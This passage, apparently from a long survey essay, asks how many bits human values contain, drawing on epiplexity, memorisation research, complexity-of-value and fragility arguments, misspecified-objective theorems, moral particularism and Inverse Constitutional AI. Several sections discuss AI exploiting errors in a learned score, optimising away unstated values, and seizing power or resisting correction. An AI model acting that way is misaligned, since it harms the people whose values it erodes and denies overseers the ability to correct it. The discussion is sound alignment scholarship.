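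Being told the cause can also help a learner. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a risk model that learns about crises from simulated market data. If the model also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse, because there is little left to discover. People sometimes provide a similar shortcut when they explain a choice, as the Liverpool supporter would by mentioning a childhood near the stadium.

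### Memorised answers

A network's weights can store both general patterns and individual training examples, so a low loss on the training data doesn't show that it has found structure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated the two for language models. They first trained small models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a network). For real text, they used a reference model of the same family, trained on much more data. They measured how much of an example a model had memorised by how many fewer bits it needed to compress the example than the reference model did. The models memorised examples until their capacity was full, and their predictions of new text started to improve only after that.

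If the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger networks, a reward model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits. The answers to a million pairwise comparisons take up only a million bits, so the model could memorize all of them without finding any pattern. The loss-curve method avoids this problem if the network sees each comparison only once, because it records the loss before the network trains on the answer.

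A value learner should sometimes memorise. If the same question will come up again, the learner should remember a person's stable answer, even when no pattern predicts that answer.

### Measuring the split on preference data

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of epiplexity on preference data, though researchers have applied the idea elsewhere. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses it to study how much a system learns per unit of energy, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) looks for a version that takes little enough compute to train networks on directly.

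The measurement looks feasible. A reward model has to predict people's answers but not which questions they will get, and it usually starts from a pretrained language model. Finzi and colleagues define conditional versions of both quantities for such cases. $S_T(Y \mid X)$ includes only the length of the program that predicts the answers $Y$ from the questions $X$. The program can also receive a fixed string, such as the weights of a pretrained model, which doesn't add to its length.

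Suppose a researcher trains a reward model on 100,000 comparisons in a single pass. Random guessing gives a loss of one bit per comparison. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.8 over the first 50,000 comparisons and then stays there, the area between the loss curve and its final level is ½ × 50,000 × 0.2, or 5,000 bits. This area estimates the structure learned beyond what the pretrained model already provides. The answers to another 100,000 comparisons would have a time-bounded entropy of about 80,000 bits.

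Those 80,000 bits mix arbitrary detail with noise, and to separate the two, the researcher would have to ask some people the same questions again. Suppose they repeat their earlier answer 82% of the time. If every answer has the same independent chance of differing from the person's settled preference, that chance is 10%, and noise accounts for about 0.47 of the 0.8 bits per comparison. The other 0.33 bits come from settled preferences that the model failed to predict. This is a lower bound on the arbitrary detail, because a single noisy answer gives only partial information about the preference behind it.

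Two further runs would help to interpret that figure. A model that also receives each person's earlier answers might predict some of the remaining preferences, which would count as structure within that person's values. A larger model trained for longer might predict others, and if the loss kept falling with more computing, the 0.33 bits would reflect the learner's limits as well as the people's values. The researcher would also have to choose which data the model is given and which it predicts. Finzi and colleagues found that both epiplexity and entropy rose when they put the final board position before the moves in a set of chess games instead of after them. Predicting people's choices from the reasons they give could likewise produce a different split from predicting their reasons from their choices.

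The closest existing results are the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured, which cover instruction following but not preferences. These lengths depend heavily on the starting model. A model that had only been pretrained could need a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach the best scores. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shortened the programs needed for the same scores by several orders of magnitude. Since developers often use people's preferences in post-training, a post-trained model probably already has much of the shared structure in its weights, so a researcher who started from one would count only what was left.

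## How many bits do human values contain, and do all of them matter?

Nobody has measured how many bits human values contain, but people have argued that the number is large and have roughly estimated it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument under the name "complexity of value".

### The complexity-of-value thesis

Yudkowsky's thesis, as Arbital puts it, is that to do the right things "without further looking at humans", an AI needs preferences that contain a large amount of data, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. But an AI that keeps asking people questions can take in that data later, and Arbital treats value learning as one of the remedies that complex values call for.

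The thesis also assumes limits on computing. According to Arbital, a very simple machine might pick out human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appeared. But this would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and create and discard perhaps a hundred billion intelligent species. So the claim is only that no short specification exists that developers could reliably identify and acceptably run.

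Arbital's case starts from Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. Freer people are usually happier, so valuing freedom only for the happiness it brings may work for small changes. But a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have better options than freedom, such as producing large numbers of brains set to maximum happiness. The entry also imagines someone explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI and correcting its proposals. The AI first suggests tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

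According to Arbital, factual questions differ from questions of value because a few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses, help with all of them. For example, humans evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, but could later work out general relativity. If values have no similar set of core principles, an AI that behaves well in many familiar situations may still fail in a very different one.

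Arbital also argues that because most strings are incompressible, we should expect attempts to reduce all value to one simple principle to fail. But this applies to strings picked at random, and neither evolution nor culture produces values that way. The person with a million preferences, most of which follow a 200-bit rule, already has compressible preferences. The argument is a reason to distrust any particular reduction, but it can't establish how far values can be compressed.

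### From the genome to a library

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, estimates how many bits human values contain. It begins with an upper bound that assumes an AI with unlimited computing power. Given the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, and some data on biochemistry and climate, such an AI could simulate entire human societies and study what they value.

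The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the whole genome comes to about 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. With the crops and the other data, the essay puts the total at around 10 gigabytes. This may be ten or a hundred times too high, because much of our DNA probably has little effect, and some of the rest is predictable from the species' survival.

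No realistic AI could run the simulation, so the essay also estimates how much usable data a system only slightly smarter than humans would need. The high estimate is a library with a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, sociology and ecology. That is 10 million pages, or 100 gigabytes at 10,000 bytes a page, and perhaps a terabyte if the books have many illustrations.

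The low estimate is based on zookeepers, who keep animals alive and breed many of them without simulating any cells. Ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine would take about 100 megabytes. The essay's estimate for parenting is the same. A handful of good books, perhaps 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve how someone raises a child, and the essay's guess is that the whole skill takes about ten times as much. The full range is $10^8$ to $10^{12}$ bytes, which would fit on a USB stick.

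The top of this range is a hundred times the genome bound. The two are compatible because a reader with limited computing power needs many of the genome's consequences written out. But most of a medical textbook is about how bodies work, and much of its advice follows from biology once we know that people want to live and avoid pain. So counting the whole library probably overestimates how many bits belong to values rather than to facts.

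The estimates also leave out whatever is peculiar to one person. If each of eight billion people has 10,000 bits of personal detail, like the person with a million preferences, recording all of it would take 10 terabytes, ten times the essay's highest figure. The low estimate of 100 megabytes also assumes the AI has a language model, to match human parents' ability to imagine how other people will react, but doesn't count the model's size. It is therefore an estimate of the complexity of human values conditional on that model.

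### What a short genome leaves open

A genome doesn't determine a person's values by itself. Write $G$ for the genome, $E$ for everything that happens to a person from conception onwards, and $V$ for the values they end up with. If an unlimited computer could work out $V$ from $G$ and $E$, then

$$K(V \mid E) \le K(G) + O(1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad K(V) \le K(G) + K(E) + O(1)$$

The genome limits how many bits are needed to specify a person's values on top of their experience, but it doesn't limit the total. The LessWrong essay acknowledges this and excludes history and social context from its bound.

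Experience could add a lot of information. If a child hears 10,000 words a day, and each word carries 10 bits that the child couldn't have predicted, speech alone would supply about 660 million bits over eighteen years, roughly a tenth of the information in the genome. Most of this information probably doesn't affect anyone's values, but the same may be true of most of the genome.

We therefore need to distinguish values from whatever generates them. The innate part could be small, perhaps a few hundred crude mechanisms, each about as complex as a detector that responds to anything resembling a face. It could still generate complicated values because it works on a lifetime of data. Yudkowsky's thesis is about the values themselves, so it could be true even if the innate part is simple.

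If researchers found the generators, they could run them in an AI on data similar to what people in a given culture grow up with. In principle, the AI should then arrive at values within the normal range for that culture. Deciding which parts of human biology to include would be difficult. The genes that build the brain may not be enough, because thyroid disorders affect mood and people whose skin felt no pain would probably want different things. The method also wouldn't recover a particular person's values, only values that somebody could have had. Someone's arbitrary details depend on events in their own life, so an AI that doesn't know about those events would still have to ask the person what they value.

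### Pointing to values instead of stating them

A description of values can be much shorter if the reader already knows a lot about people. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes another Arbital entry, which suggests that a rule for working out our values from all the available evidence could be much simpler than a direct statement of them. The entry adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

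Language models offer another way to do this. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, another LessWrong essay, argues that a pretrained model already represents human values very well, so further training only has to give them priority. Training the model to follow an alien morality that appears nowhere in human writing would be much harder.

Suppose a model has a million concepts, and one of them is exactly what people value. Picking it out takes only 20 bits. But the model will also have concepts of what people say they value, what they approve of when asked, and what gets a high rating from a tired annotator. The 20 bits have to select the right concept, and if the model lacks it, the AI gets the errors of the nearest substitute. Those bits also can't supply anything the model never learned, such as which mug a particular person prefers.

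Some of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured were much shorter than the 151 kilobytes mentioned earlier. On a set of school maths problems, none of their three pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Raising it to 78.4% took the 151-kilobyte program, which is roughly 275 times as long, and longer programs hardly improved on that. These lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs may achieve the same scores.

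Values might follow the same pattern, where the broad outline takes a few kilobits to specify and the rest takes far more. But the solution to a maths problem follows from rules that everyone shares, whereas someone's tastes may depend on events that no training text mentions. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that a few bits could point to the structure in human values than to the arbitrary detail.

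### Knowing values and being moved by them

Barnett based his own argument on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended rather than what they literally asked. He took this as evidence that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had overestimated the difficulty of the "value identification problem", the problem of specifying a function that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

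An AI that privately understood human values wouldn't solve this problem, because it might lie about them or stay silent, but anyone could get GPT-4's judgements by asking. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answer as a human value function. He counted such a function as adequate if it was about as accurate as an ordinary person. His argument relies on general impressions of GPT-4's behaviour rather than a measurement of its accuracy.

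Barnett summarizes the reply from Yudkowsky's side as saying that they never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares, but maintains that the same people also expected specifying those values to be hard. Nate Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

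We have reason to expect an AI to learn what humans value more easily than it comes to share those values. Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, which pushes the belief towards the truth, but nothing in the world corrects a goal in the same way. Training a model to predict text therefore makes it represent human values more accurately without necessarily making it pursue them. On this view, the number of bits still matters because developers have to get those bits into the AI's goals as well as its knowledge.

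In a later, more hopeful essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that today's models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. Humans didn't have the concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection couldn't use it to shape human motivations. This difference makes it more plausible that knowledge of a value will carry over into motivation, but it doesn't show how completely.

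Barnett also anticipates the objection that a value function must be better than an ordinary person's judgement, and rejects that standard as unreasonable. Whether it is unreasonable depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do.

### When a goal leaves something out

Yudkowsky compares values to a phone number, according to *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*. Dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Arbital suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might create none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing 50 bytes might contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness.

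This idea is usually called value fragility. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines it as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The main argument for it is that two measures of value can agree closely on ordinary options but disagree on extreme ones. An AI that searches a vast space for the highest score on the wrong measure may therefore find something no better, by the right measure, than a random point in that space. Carlsmith considers this argument suggestive but not airtight, because it doesn't establish when the two measures stop agreeing.

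*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more exact result for goals that leave something out entirely. In its model, the state of the world $s$ consists of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ and a function $C(s)$ both increase with every attribute. $C(s)$ represents limited resources, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot gets a fixed goal that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it gradually raises its score on that goal as high as it can.

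If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the goal doesn't mention ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the goal does mention, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. A robot that maximises only revenue plus engagement will raise each of those to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero, so utility falls to about 14.1, a loss of 29%.

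That is bad but not catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states at least as good as $u$ must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed goal that omits an attribute eventually takes utility below any chosen level.

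A smaller example makes the conditions easier to see. Suppose there are two attributes with $x + y \le 0$, and

$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$$

so that each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. Both start at zero, which gives a utility of −2. A robot that cares only about $x$ will raise it and lower $y$ to pay for it. At $x = 5$ and $y = -5$, utility is about −148, and it keeps falling. If $y$ can't go below −1, however, the process stops at a utility of about −3.1. And if utility were simply $x + y$, the set of good states would not be compact, and a robot that wasted nothing would do no harm at all, because each loss in $y$ would come with an equal gain in $x$.

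The theorem doesn't apply to a goal that includes everything but gets the weights slightly wrong. In the content example, suppose the robot's goal gives revenue and engagement a weight of 1.1 and the other two a weight of 0.9. The robot will settle on a state with a utility of about 19.9 out of 20. Misjudging every weight by 10% lowers utility by only half a percent, compared with 29% for leaving out two attributes. The loss is this small only because the limit is on the sum of squares, so the further the robot pushes one attribute, the more it must give up of the others for each additional gain. If it could trade the attributes one for one, the same error would lead it to drop diversity and well-being completely.

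### Which errors are likely

A phone number is fragile because one wrong digit reaches an unrelated person. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that human values are probably not fragile in this way. People's descriptions of what a bad parent did wrong are usually short, and the mistakes are obvious. A zookeeper who got only 90% of the job right would probably kill the animals quickly, but the essay suggests that going from 99% to 99.99% only separates good zookeepers from perfect ones. Similarly, most parts of an airliner's seats, galley and toilets can fail without causing a crash.

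The percentages can still mislead, because it matters whether the errors are in the essentials. The essay's counterexample is a doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure the common cold. For the person with a million preferences, one wrong bit in the 10,000 bits of detail changes a single answer, while one wrong bit in the 200-bit rule could change hundreds of thousands.

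How much each bit matters also depends on how the description is written. The shortest program for an object has no redundancy, so a random change to it will often produce something very different or nothing at all, just as a damaged compressed file may be impossible to open. Arbital's example of cutting bytes from an exact definition may therefore be better evidence about compressed descriptions than about values. A learner trained on many examples rarely makes such errors.

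The AI researcher Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, compares human values to faces. Someone who writes a description of a face by hand might forget to mention nostrils, which is like forgetting to tell an AI that consciousness is good. A modern machine-learning system trained on many faces also learns them imperfectly, but the faces it generates mostly look like faces. Grace expects learned values to be wrong in similarly mild ways.

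A commenter on Grace's essay objects that an AI trying to maximise a learned score would look for errors in the score and exploit them. The objection is serious because a model may wrongly rate some strange images as excellent faces. A system that draws a typical face can ignore those images, but a system that searches for the highest-rated image may select one of them. The LessWrong essay is otherwise optimistic, but it makes a related exception for fields such as security, where an intelligent opponent is looking for mistakes.

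If small differences in values were always fatal under extreme optimisation, humans would have the same problem with one another. Carlsmith mentions friends who see nothing wrong with spending eternity in a machine that provides ideal experiences, a future that Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Carlsmith thinks many people would still create a future far better than a worthless one, but he finds nothing in the general argument for fragility that exempts humans.

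It seems likely that some differences in values are disastrous but most are not. If every bit mattered, any one person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to everyone else, because people differ in thousands of arbitrary details. However, nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which differences are disastrous.

### Whether people can still correct the error

In the essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimised for them hard enough. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even when it has the opportunity. That refusal constrains what the AI does without specifying the whole future it wants, so it can tolerate more error. Image classifiers, for comparison, make mistakes no human would make on specially designed pictures,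 yet many are reliable enough for practical use.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to build this kind of AI to fail as well. Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain a system smarter than humans. If the approach worked, though, the AI would initially need only the bits of human values that keep it obedient and open to correction, and people could supply others as they became relevant.

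A commenter on Arbital's entry doubts that the complexity of our values makes much practical difference. Even if everyone were certain that all they wanted was as much diamond as possible, the commenter argues, nobody should be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification of that goal. A reply on the same page suggests that complexity might still matter, because if even "paint all the cars pink" is difficult to specify in a way that rules out disastrous side effects, an obedient AI with modest tasks will still need a good deal of the detail in our values.

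Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which can rarely cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is also routinely impossible to specify rewards perfectly, and that AI researchers should design for a lasting gap between what the machine pursues and what people want. One solution from economics is to write an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when more information is available.

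Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two such remedies, assuming that utility has diminishing returns and that resources become steadily harder to convert. The first is to make the robot keep unchanged every attribute that its goal doesn't mention. Any increase in its score is then a real gain for the person, provided that the goal gives the mentioned attributes the same value as the person does. But it is hard to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has specified.

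The second remedy is to let the person replace the goal at regular intervals. This fails against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, so the person's best choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can name the $J$ attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot work for a while, then name a new set. Each step makes the person better off until the most important $J + 1$ attributes all matter equally at the margin.

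Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the person names only the one attribute that matters most at the margin and the one that matters least, and the robot leaves all the others unchanged. This process converges to the best possible state. The person never has to write down all $L$ attributes in a single goal, but does have to recognise at every step which ones matter most and least.

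These guarantees require the robot to let people change its goal, and people have to do so often enough. If the world changes at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and the person intervenes every $\delta$ units of time, the state can move at most $\varepsilon\delta$ before the next correction. It has to stay within the region where the current goal is still a good guide. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that works ten times as fast therefore needs correcting ten times as often. Grace raises the same issue less formally by comparing how fast people can correct AI systems with how fast the systems' influence grows.

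## Must moral judgements follow a pattern in order to be learned?

Arbital's claim that no simple rule generates human values resembles an older view in moral philosophy, particularism, which denies that moral judgement depends on principles. Generalists hold that it does. Neither side measures how complex values are, but one argument in their dispute concerns how much structure a learner can expect to find. Children learn words such as "cruel" and "kind" from a few examples, then apply them to new cases much as their teachers would. It is hard to see how they could do this if the cases had nothing in common.

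### Virtue without a rulebook

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that someone who reliably acts kindly when a situation calls for it does not deduce what to do from general principles and the facts. He thinks nobody could write down a reasonably adult moral outlook as a set of such principles. However carefully someone drew up the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even to the person who wrote them and hadn't changed their mind. At best, as Aristotle held, we can get generalisations that are true for the most part.

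According to McDowell, a kind person has an ability to see which fact about a situation matters. Someone may miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend because the friend's trouble stands out as the important fact. McDowell denies that anyone could draw up in advance a fixed ranking of concerns that covers every situation, although such a ranking would also explain this choice.

McDowell argues that a new moral judgement can be consistent with earlier ones without a rule that makes it so. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes the correct series up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything the pupil had said and done before was compatible with this. We are rightly confident that ordinary pupils won't do it, but assuming they follow an inner rule gives us no more reason for confidence, because the only evidence for the rule is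 the same finite stretch of behaviour. McDowell thinks our confidence rests on what the philosopher Stanley Cavell called shared "routes of interest and feeling", including a shared sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this, the lack of a formula doesn't make moral judgement defective.

Moral teachers show pupils what to do in a few cases and say a little about why, but never state a complete principle. McDowell finds it remarkable that pupils can then handle new cases, but he thinks it would be even harder to explain how they guessed a universal formula from so little.

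### Concepts without a shape

Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a relation called supervenience. In a 1981 paper that Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes at length, McDowell pointed out that this leaves open the possibility that, however many cruel acts we list in non-moral terms, those terms give us no way to group exactly these acts together. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if its instances can't be grouped in non-moral terms.

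The philosopher Margaret Little points out that cruel acts can differ widely. Kicking a dog, making fun of a sensitive person, and forgetting to invite a friend to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap isn't being cruel. Little argues that we can't say what the cruel acts share, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, considers an outsider who doesn't engage with the evaluations behind such a word. If a non-moral pattern matched the word's use, the outsider could learn to imitate how insiders use it, but Roberts finds it implausible that they could.

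Väyrynen distinguishes two claims about shapelessness. The weaker claim is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include any non-moral pattern. The stronger claim is that cruel acts have no such pattern, even one that people who understand the word have yet to discover. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature, and notes that a pattern merely too complex to put into words wouldn't establish it. "Horse", "red" and "painful" are also hard to define without using the word itself, so our failure to define "cruel" may have little to do with morality.

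### Features that change sides

Moral philosophers usually look for features whose moral significance is constant. Levine's *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* gives the example of a complicated case of adultery, where we might not know what to conclude but think we know whether deceit and love each count for or against the act. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds instead that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, or not count at all. This view is known as holism about reasons.

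The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark. But if the remark is also offensive, the humour may no longer be a reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. The humour may count only if the audience is receptive, and it may count for more if the mood is too sombre.

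Whether a joke is cruel can depend on its circumstances in the same way. Suppose someone jokes about a colleague's baldness. The joke is usually crueller if the colleague is in the room, because he has to sit through it. But if the two are friends who always tease each other face to face, telling the joke behind his back may be crueller. His presence can make the joke more or less cruel, yet a short rule covers both situations: the joke is cruel if he is present and they don't tease each other, or if he is absent and they do.

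So holism doesn't imply that there are no principles, as generalists have pointed out. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". Holism also doesn't settle how much structure there is. Suppose that twenty yes/no features can affect whether a joke is cruel, such as whether the colleague minds being bald and whether the teller is his manager. These features have $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible combinations. If the verdict on each combination were independent of the others, recording them all would take about a million bits. Holism is compatible with verdicts that are independent in this way, and also with the one-sentence rule.

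Particularists can accept that some moral principles exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of their view is that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, and that principles are at best crutches for people who lack moral sensitivity.

### The argument from learning

The main argument against shapelessness comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularism against them and sets out their reasoning, which has four steps:

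1. People are competent with moral words. Given enough examples, they can tell whether a word applies to a new case, or that it is indeterminate whether it does.
2. People are finite and learn from finitely many cases, so they can't have learned a word by meeting everything it applies to.
3. The best explanation of their competence is that the cases have something in common, which they have picked up.
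4. The things a moral word applies to therefore share a pattern in their non-moral features, though it may be enormously complex.

The shared pattern needn't be a single feature. Wittgenstein argued that games have nothing in common beyond overlapping similarities. Some share a feature $F_1$, others $F_2$, and others $F_3$. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then share the feature of being $F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$. Tsu objects that some patterns of this sort are trivial, because any four games share the property of being one of those four. Description length gives a way to distinguish trivial patterns from real ones. A short "or" statement that covers an unlimited number of cases is a real pattern. One as long as the list of known cases only repeats the list, so it can't help with a new case.

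Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that moral words apply to things because of what those things are like. We may judge that breaking a promise was wrong, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that it also caused many more deaths. They argue that if the acts we call right had no pattern in non-moral terms, we couldn't apply the word so consistently.

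Supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ morally without differing in some other way, doesn't by itself show that moral judgements follow a pattern. We could flip a coin for each of a million kinds of joke and call that kind cruel if the coin came up heads. Cruelty would then supervene on the kind of joke, but there would be no pattern to learn. A stronger requirement, that similar acts get similar verdicts, depends on how we measure similarity. Tsu points out that jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals we call jade, are similar by some standards and very different by others. So the case for a pattern rests on people's ability to learn moral words.

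### Other ways to explain the learning

Most of the replies challenge the third step by explaining competence without a common feature. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, argues that we can acquire moral concepts from instances even if the instances are not similar in the way generalists require. According to Tsu, Dancy draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird more quickly than they do a penguin. This suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like, rather than a feature that all birds share. The philosopher John Horty proposes that competence consists of knowing defaults, such as "birds fly", and knowing when something overrides them, such as the bird being a penguin.

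Prototypes and defaults are still patterns, though they may well describe how people learn moral words better than a definition would. A learner who remembers a few typical cruel jokes, and calls a new one cruel if it is similar enough to them, is using a rule that consists of the remembered jokes, a measure of similarity and a cut-off. This rule can be far shorter than a list of verdicts, even if the learner cannot put the measure into words and the cruel jokes share no ordinary feature.

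Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Jay Garfield, is that a pattern people can learn must be fairly short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". This is a good reason to doubt that "game" has a short verbal definition, but people may still learn a pattern they can't put into words, just as they recognise thousands of faces without being able to say how.

A reply based on McDowell's work holds that the similarity lies in our responses rather than in the acts. Tsu's example is a grown man who dances in colourful costume for his aged parents. Someone raised in China may see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common and still not understand why they are called filial piety. Learning how people in China see their duties to their parents may help this foreigner more than watching more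 performances.

### A defence of principles

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. But they argue that moral knowledge is possible only if morality is sufficiently patterned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that only a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and that a finite number of other facts can switch them on or off in regular ways.

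In the example of the joke, this regularity greatly reduces the information needed. Suppose each of the twenty features has a weight that takes 10 bits to state, and one feature can affect another only by reversing its direction. The weights take 200 bits, and a table of which features reverse which others has 20 × 19 = 380 yes/no entries. Together with a fixed procedure for combining them, about 600 bits would replace a million, even though every feature might reverse direction.

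McKeever and Ridge argue that knowing a particular act is wrong requires only default principles, which hold other things being equal. Practical wisdom, which they take to include reliable judgement in a full range of new circumstances, requires principles without exceptions. Critics reply that real moral skill is more modest and may fail in entirely new circumstances. The critics seem right about actual people, whose observed agreement gives no evidence about cases far from any they have met. McKeever and Ridge also recommend generalism as an ideal for practical reasoning. *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?* (2015) replies that particularism gives a more defensible account of a sound reasoner.

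### Uncodifiable but compressible

McDowell's claim that no set of rules can capture a moral outlook is about what people can state. It could be true even if moral judgements are compressible, meaning that a program shorter than a full list of the judgements could reproduce them.

Let $D$ be a list of described cases and $C$ the teachers' verdicts on whether each is cruel. Let $H$ be a complete description of a pupil just before her lessons, and $t$ a record of the lessons. If she then agrees with her teachers about every case, a program could reproduce their verdicts by simulating her, so

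$$K(C \mid D, H) \le |t| + O(1)$$

This is a conditional complexity, in which the pupil's upbringing and human nature come free.

Suppose the list has a million cases, half of them cruel, and the teachers label 100 of them for the pupil. Picking out each case takes about 20 bits and labelling it takes one, so the 100 labelled cases take about 2,100 bits. A thousand words of explanation, at 10 bits a word, add 10,000. Given the pupil, about 12,100 bits are therefore enough to specify a million verdicts, although nobody involved could state a rule for cruelty.

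McDowell could accept this result. He objects to explaining competence by an inner psychological rule, but allows that a physiological mechanism might provide good scientific grounds for predicting behaviour. The simulation also predicts only what people will say. They could still be wrong, because a whole community can misapply its own words.

A learner without the pupil's sense of similarity might need far more than 12,100 bits. The only general guarantee is that

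$$K(C \mid D) \le K(H) + |t| + O(1)$$

and $K(H)$, the information in a human being, could exceed a million bits many times over. In that case the bound says nothing about whether an outsider could find a usable pattern in these cases. The argument from learning therefore gives good reason to expect structure that a human-like learner can find, and much less reason to expect structure that any learner can find.

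### Where people stop agreeing

The argument also depends on people extending what they were taught to new cases in the same way. If the pupil disagreed with her teachers about 1% of the million cases, and the disagreements followed no pattern, specifying which cases they disagreed on would take about 80,800 bits, more than six times the length of her lessons.

In some disputes, one person runs out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" McDowell insists that such hard cases can still have a correct answer. He may be right, but when equally well-taught people give different answers, their teaching isn't evidence of a shared pattern behind those answers. Tsu notes that some experimental philosophers doubt even the first step of the argument, because people may have only a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent moral judgements.

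Many preferences are never taught this way. Parents correct a child who calls a kind act cruel, but they don't usually correct one who prefers the blue mug to the green one, and nobody expects other children to develop the same preference. People who agree about which jokes are cruel may still laugh at different ones.

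## How far can human preference data be compressed?

A pupil who learns the word "cruel" from a hundred labelled cases already had most of the information she needed. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by giving it a short written list of what people prefer and counting how many real choices it predicts correctly. If a short list is enough for accurate predictions, the choices share structure that the model can use.

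### Turning choices into written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the search for such a list as a compression problem. In Constitutional AI, developers train a language model to follow a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse method starts from people's pairwise comparisons and looks for the list. Let $p_o$ be the original choices and $p_M(c)$ the choices that a language model $M$ makes when told to follow the list $c$. The aim is to find

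$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c)) \ :\ |c| \le n\,\}$$

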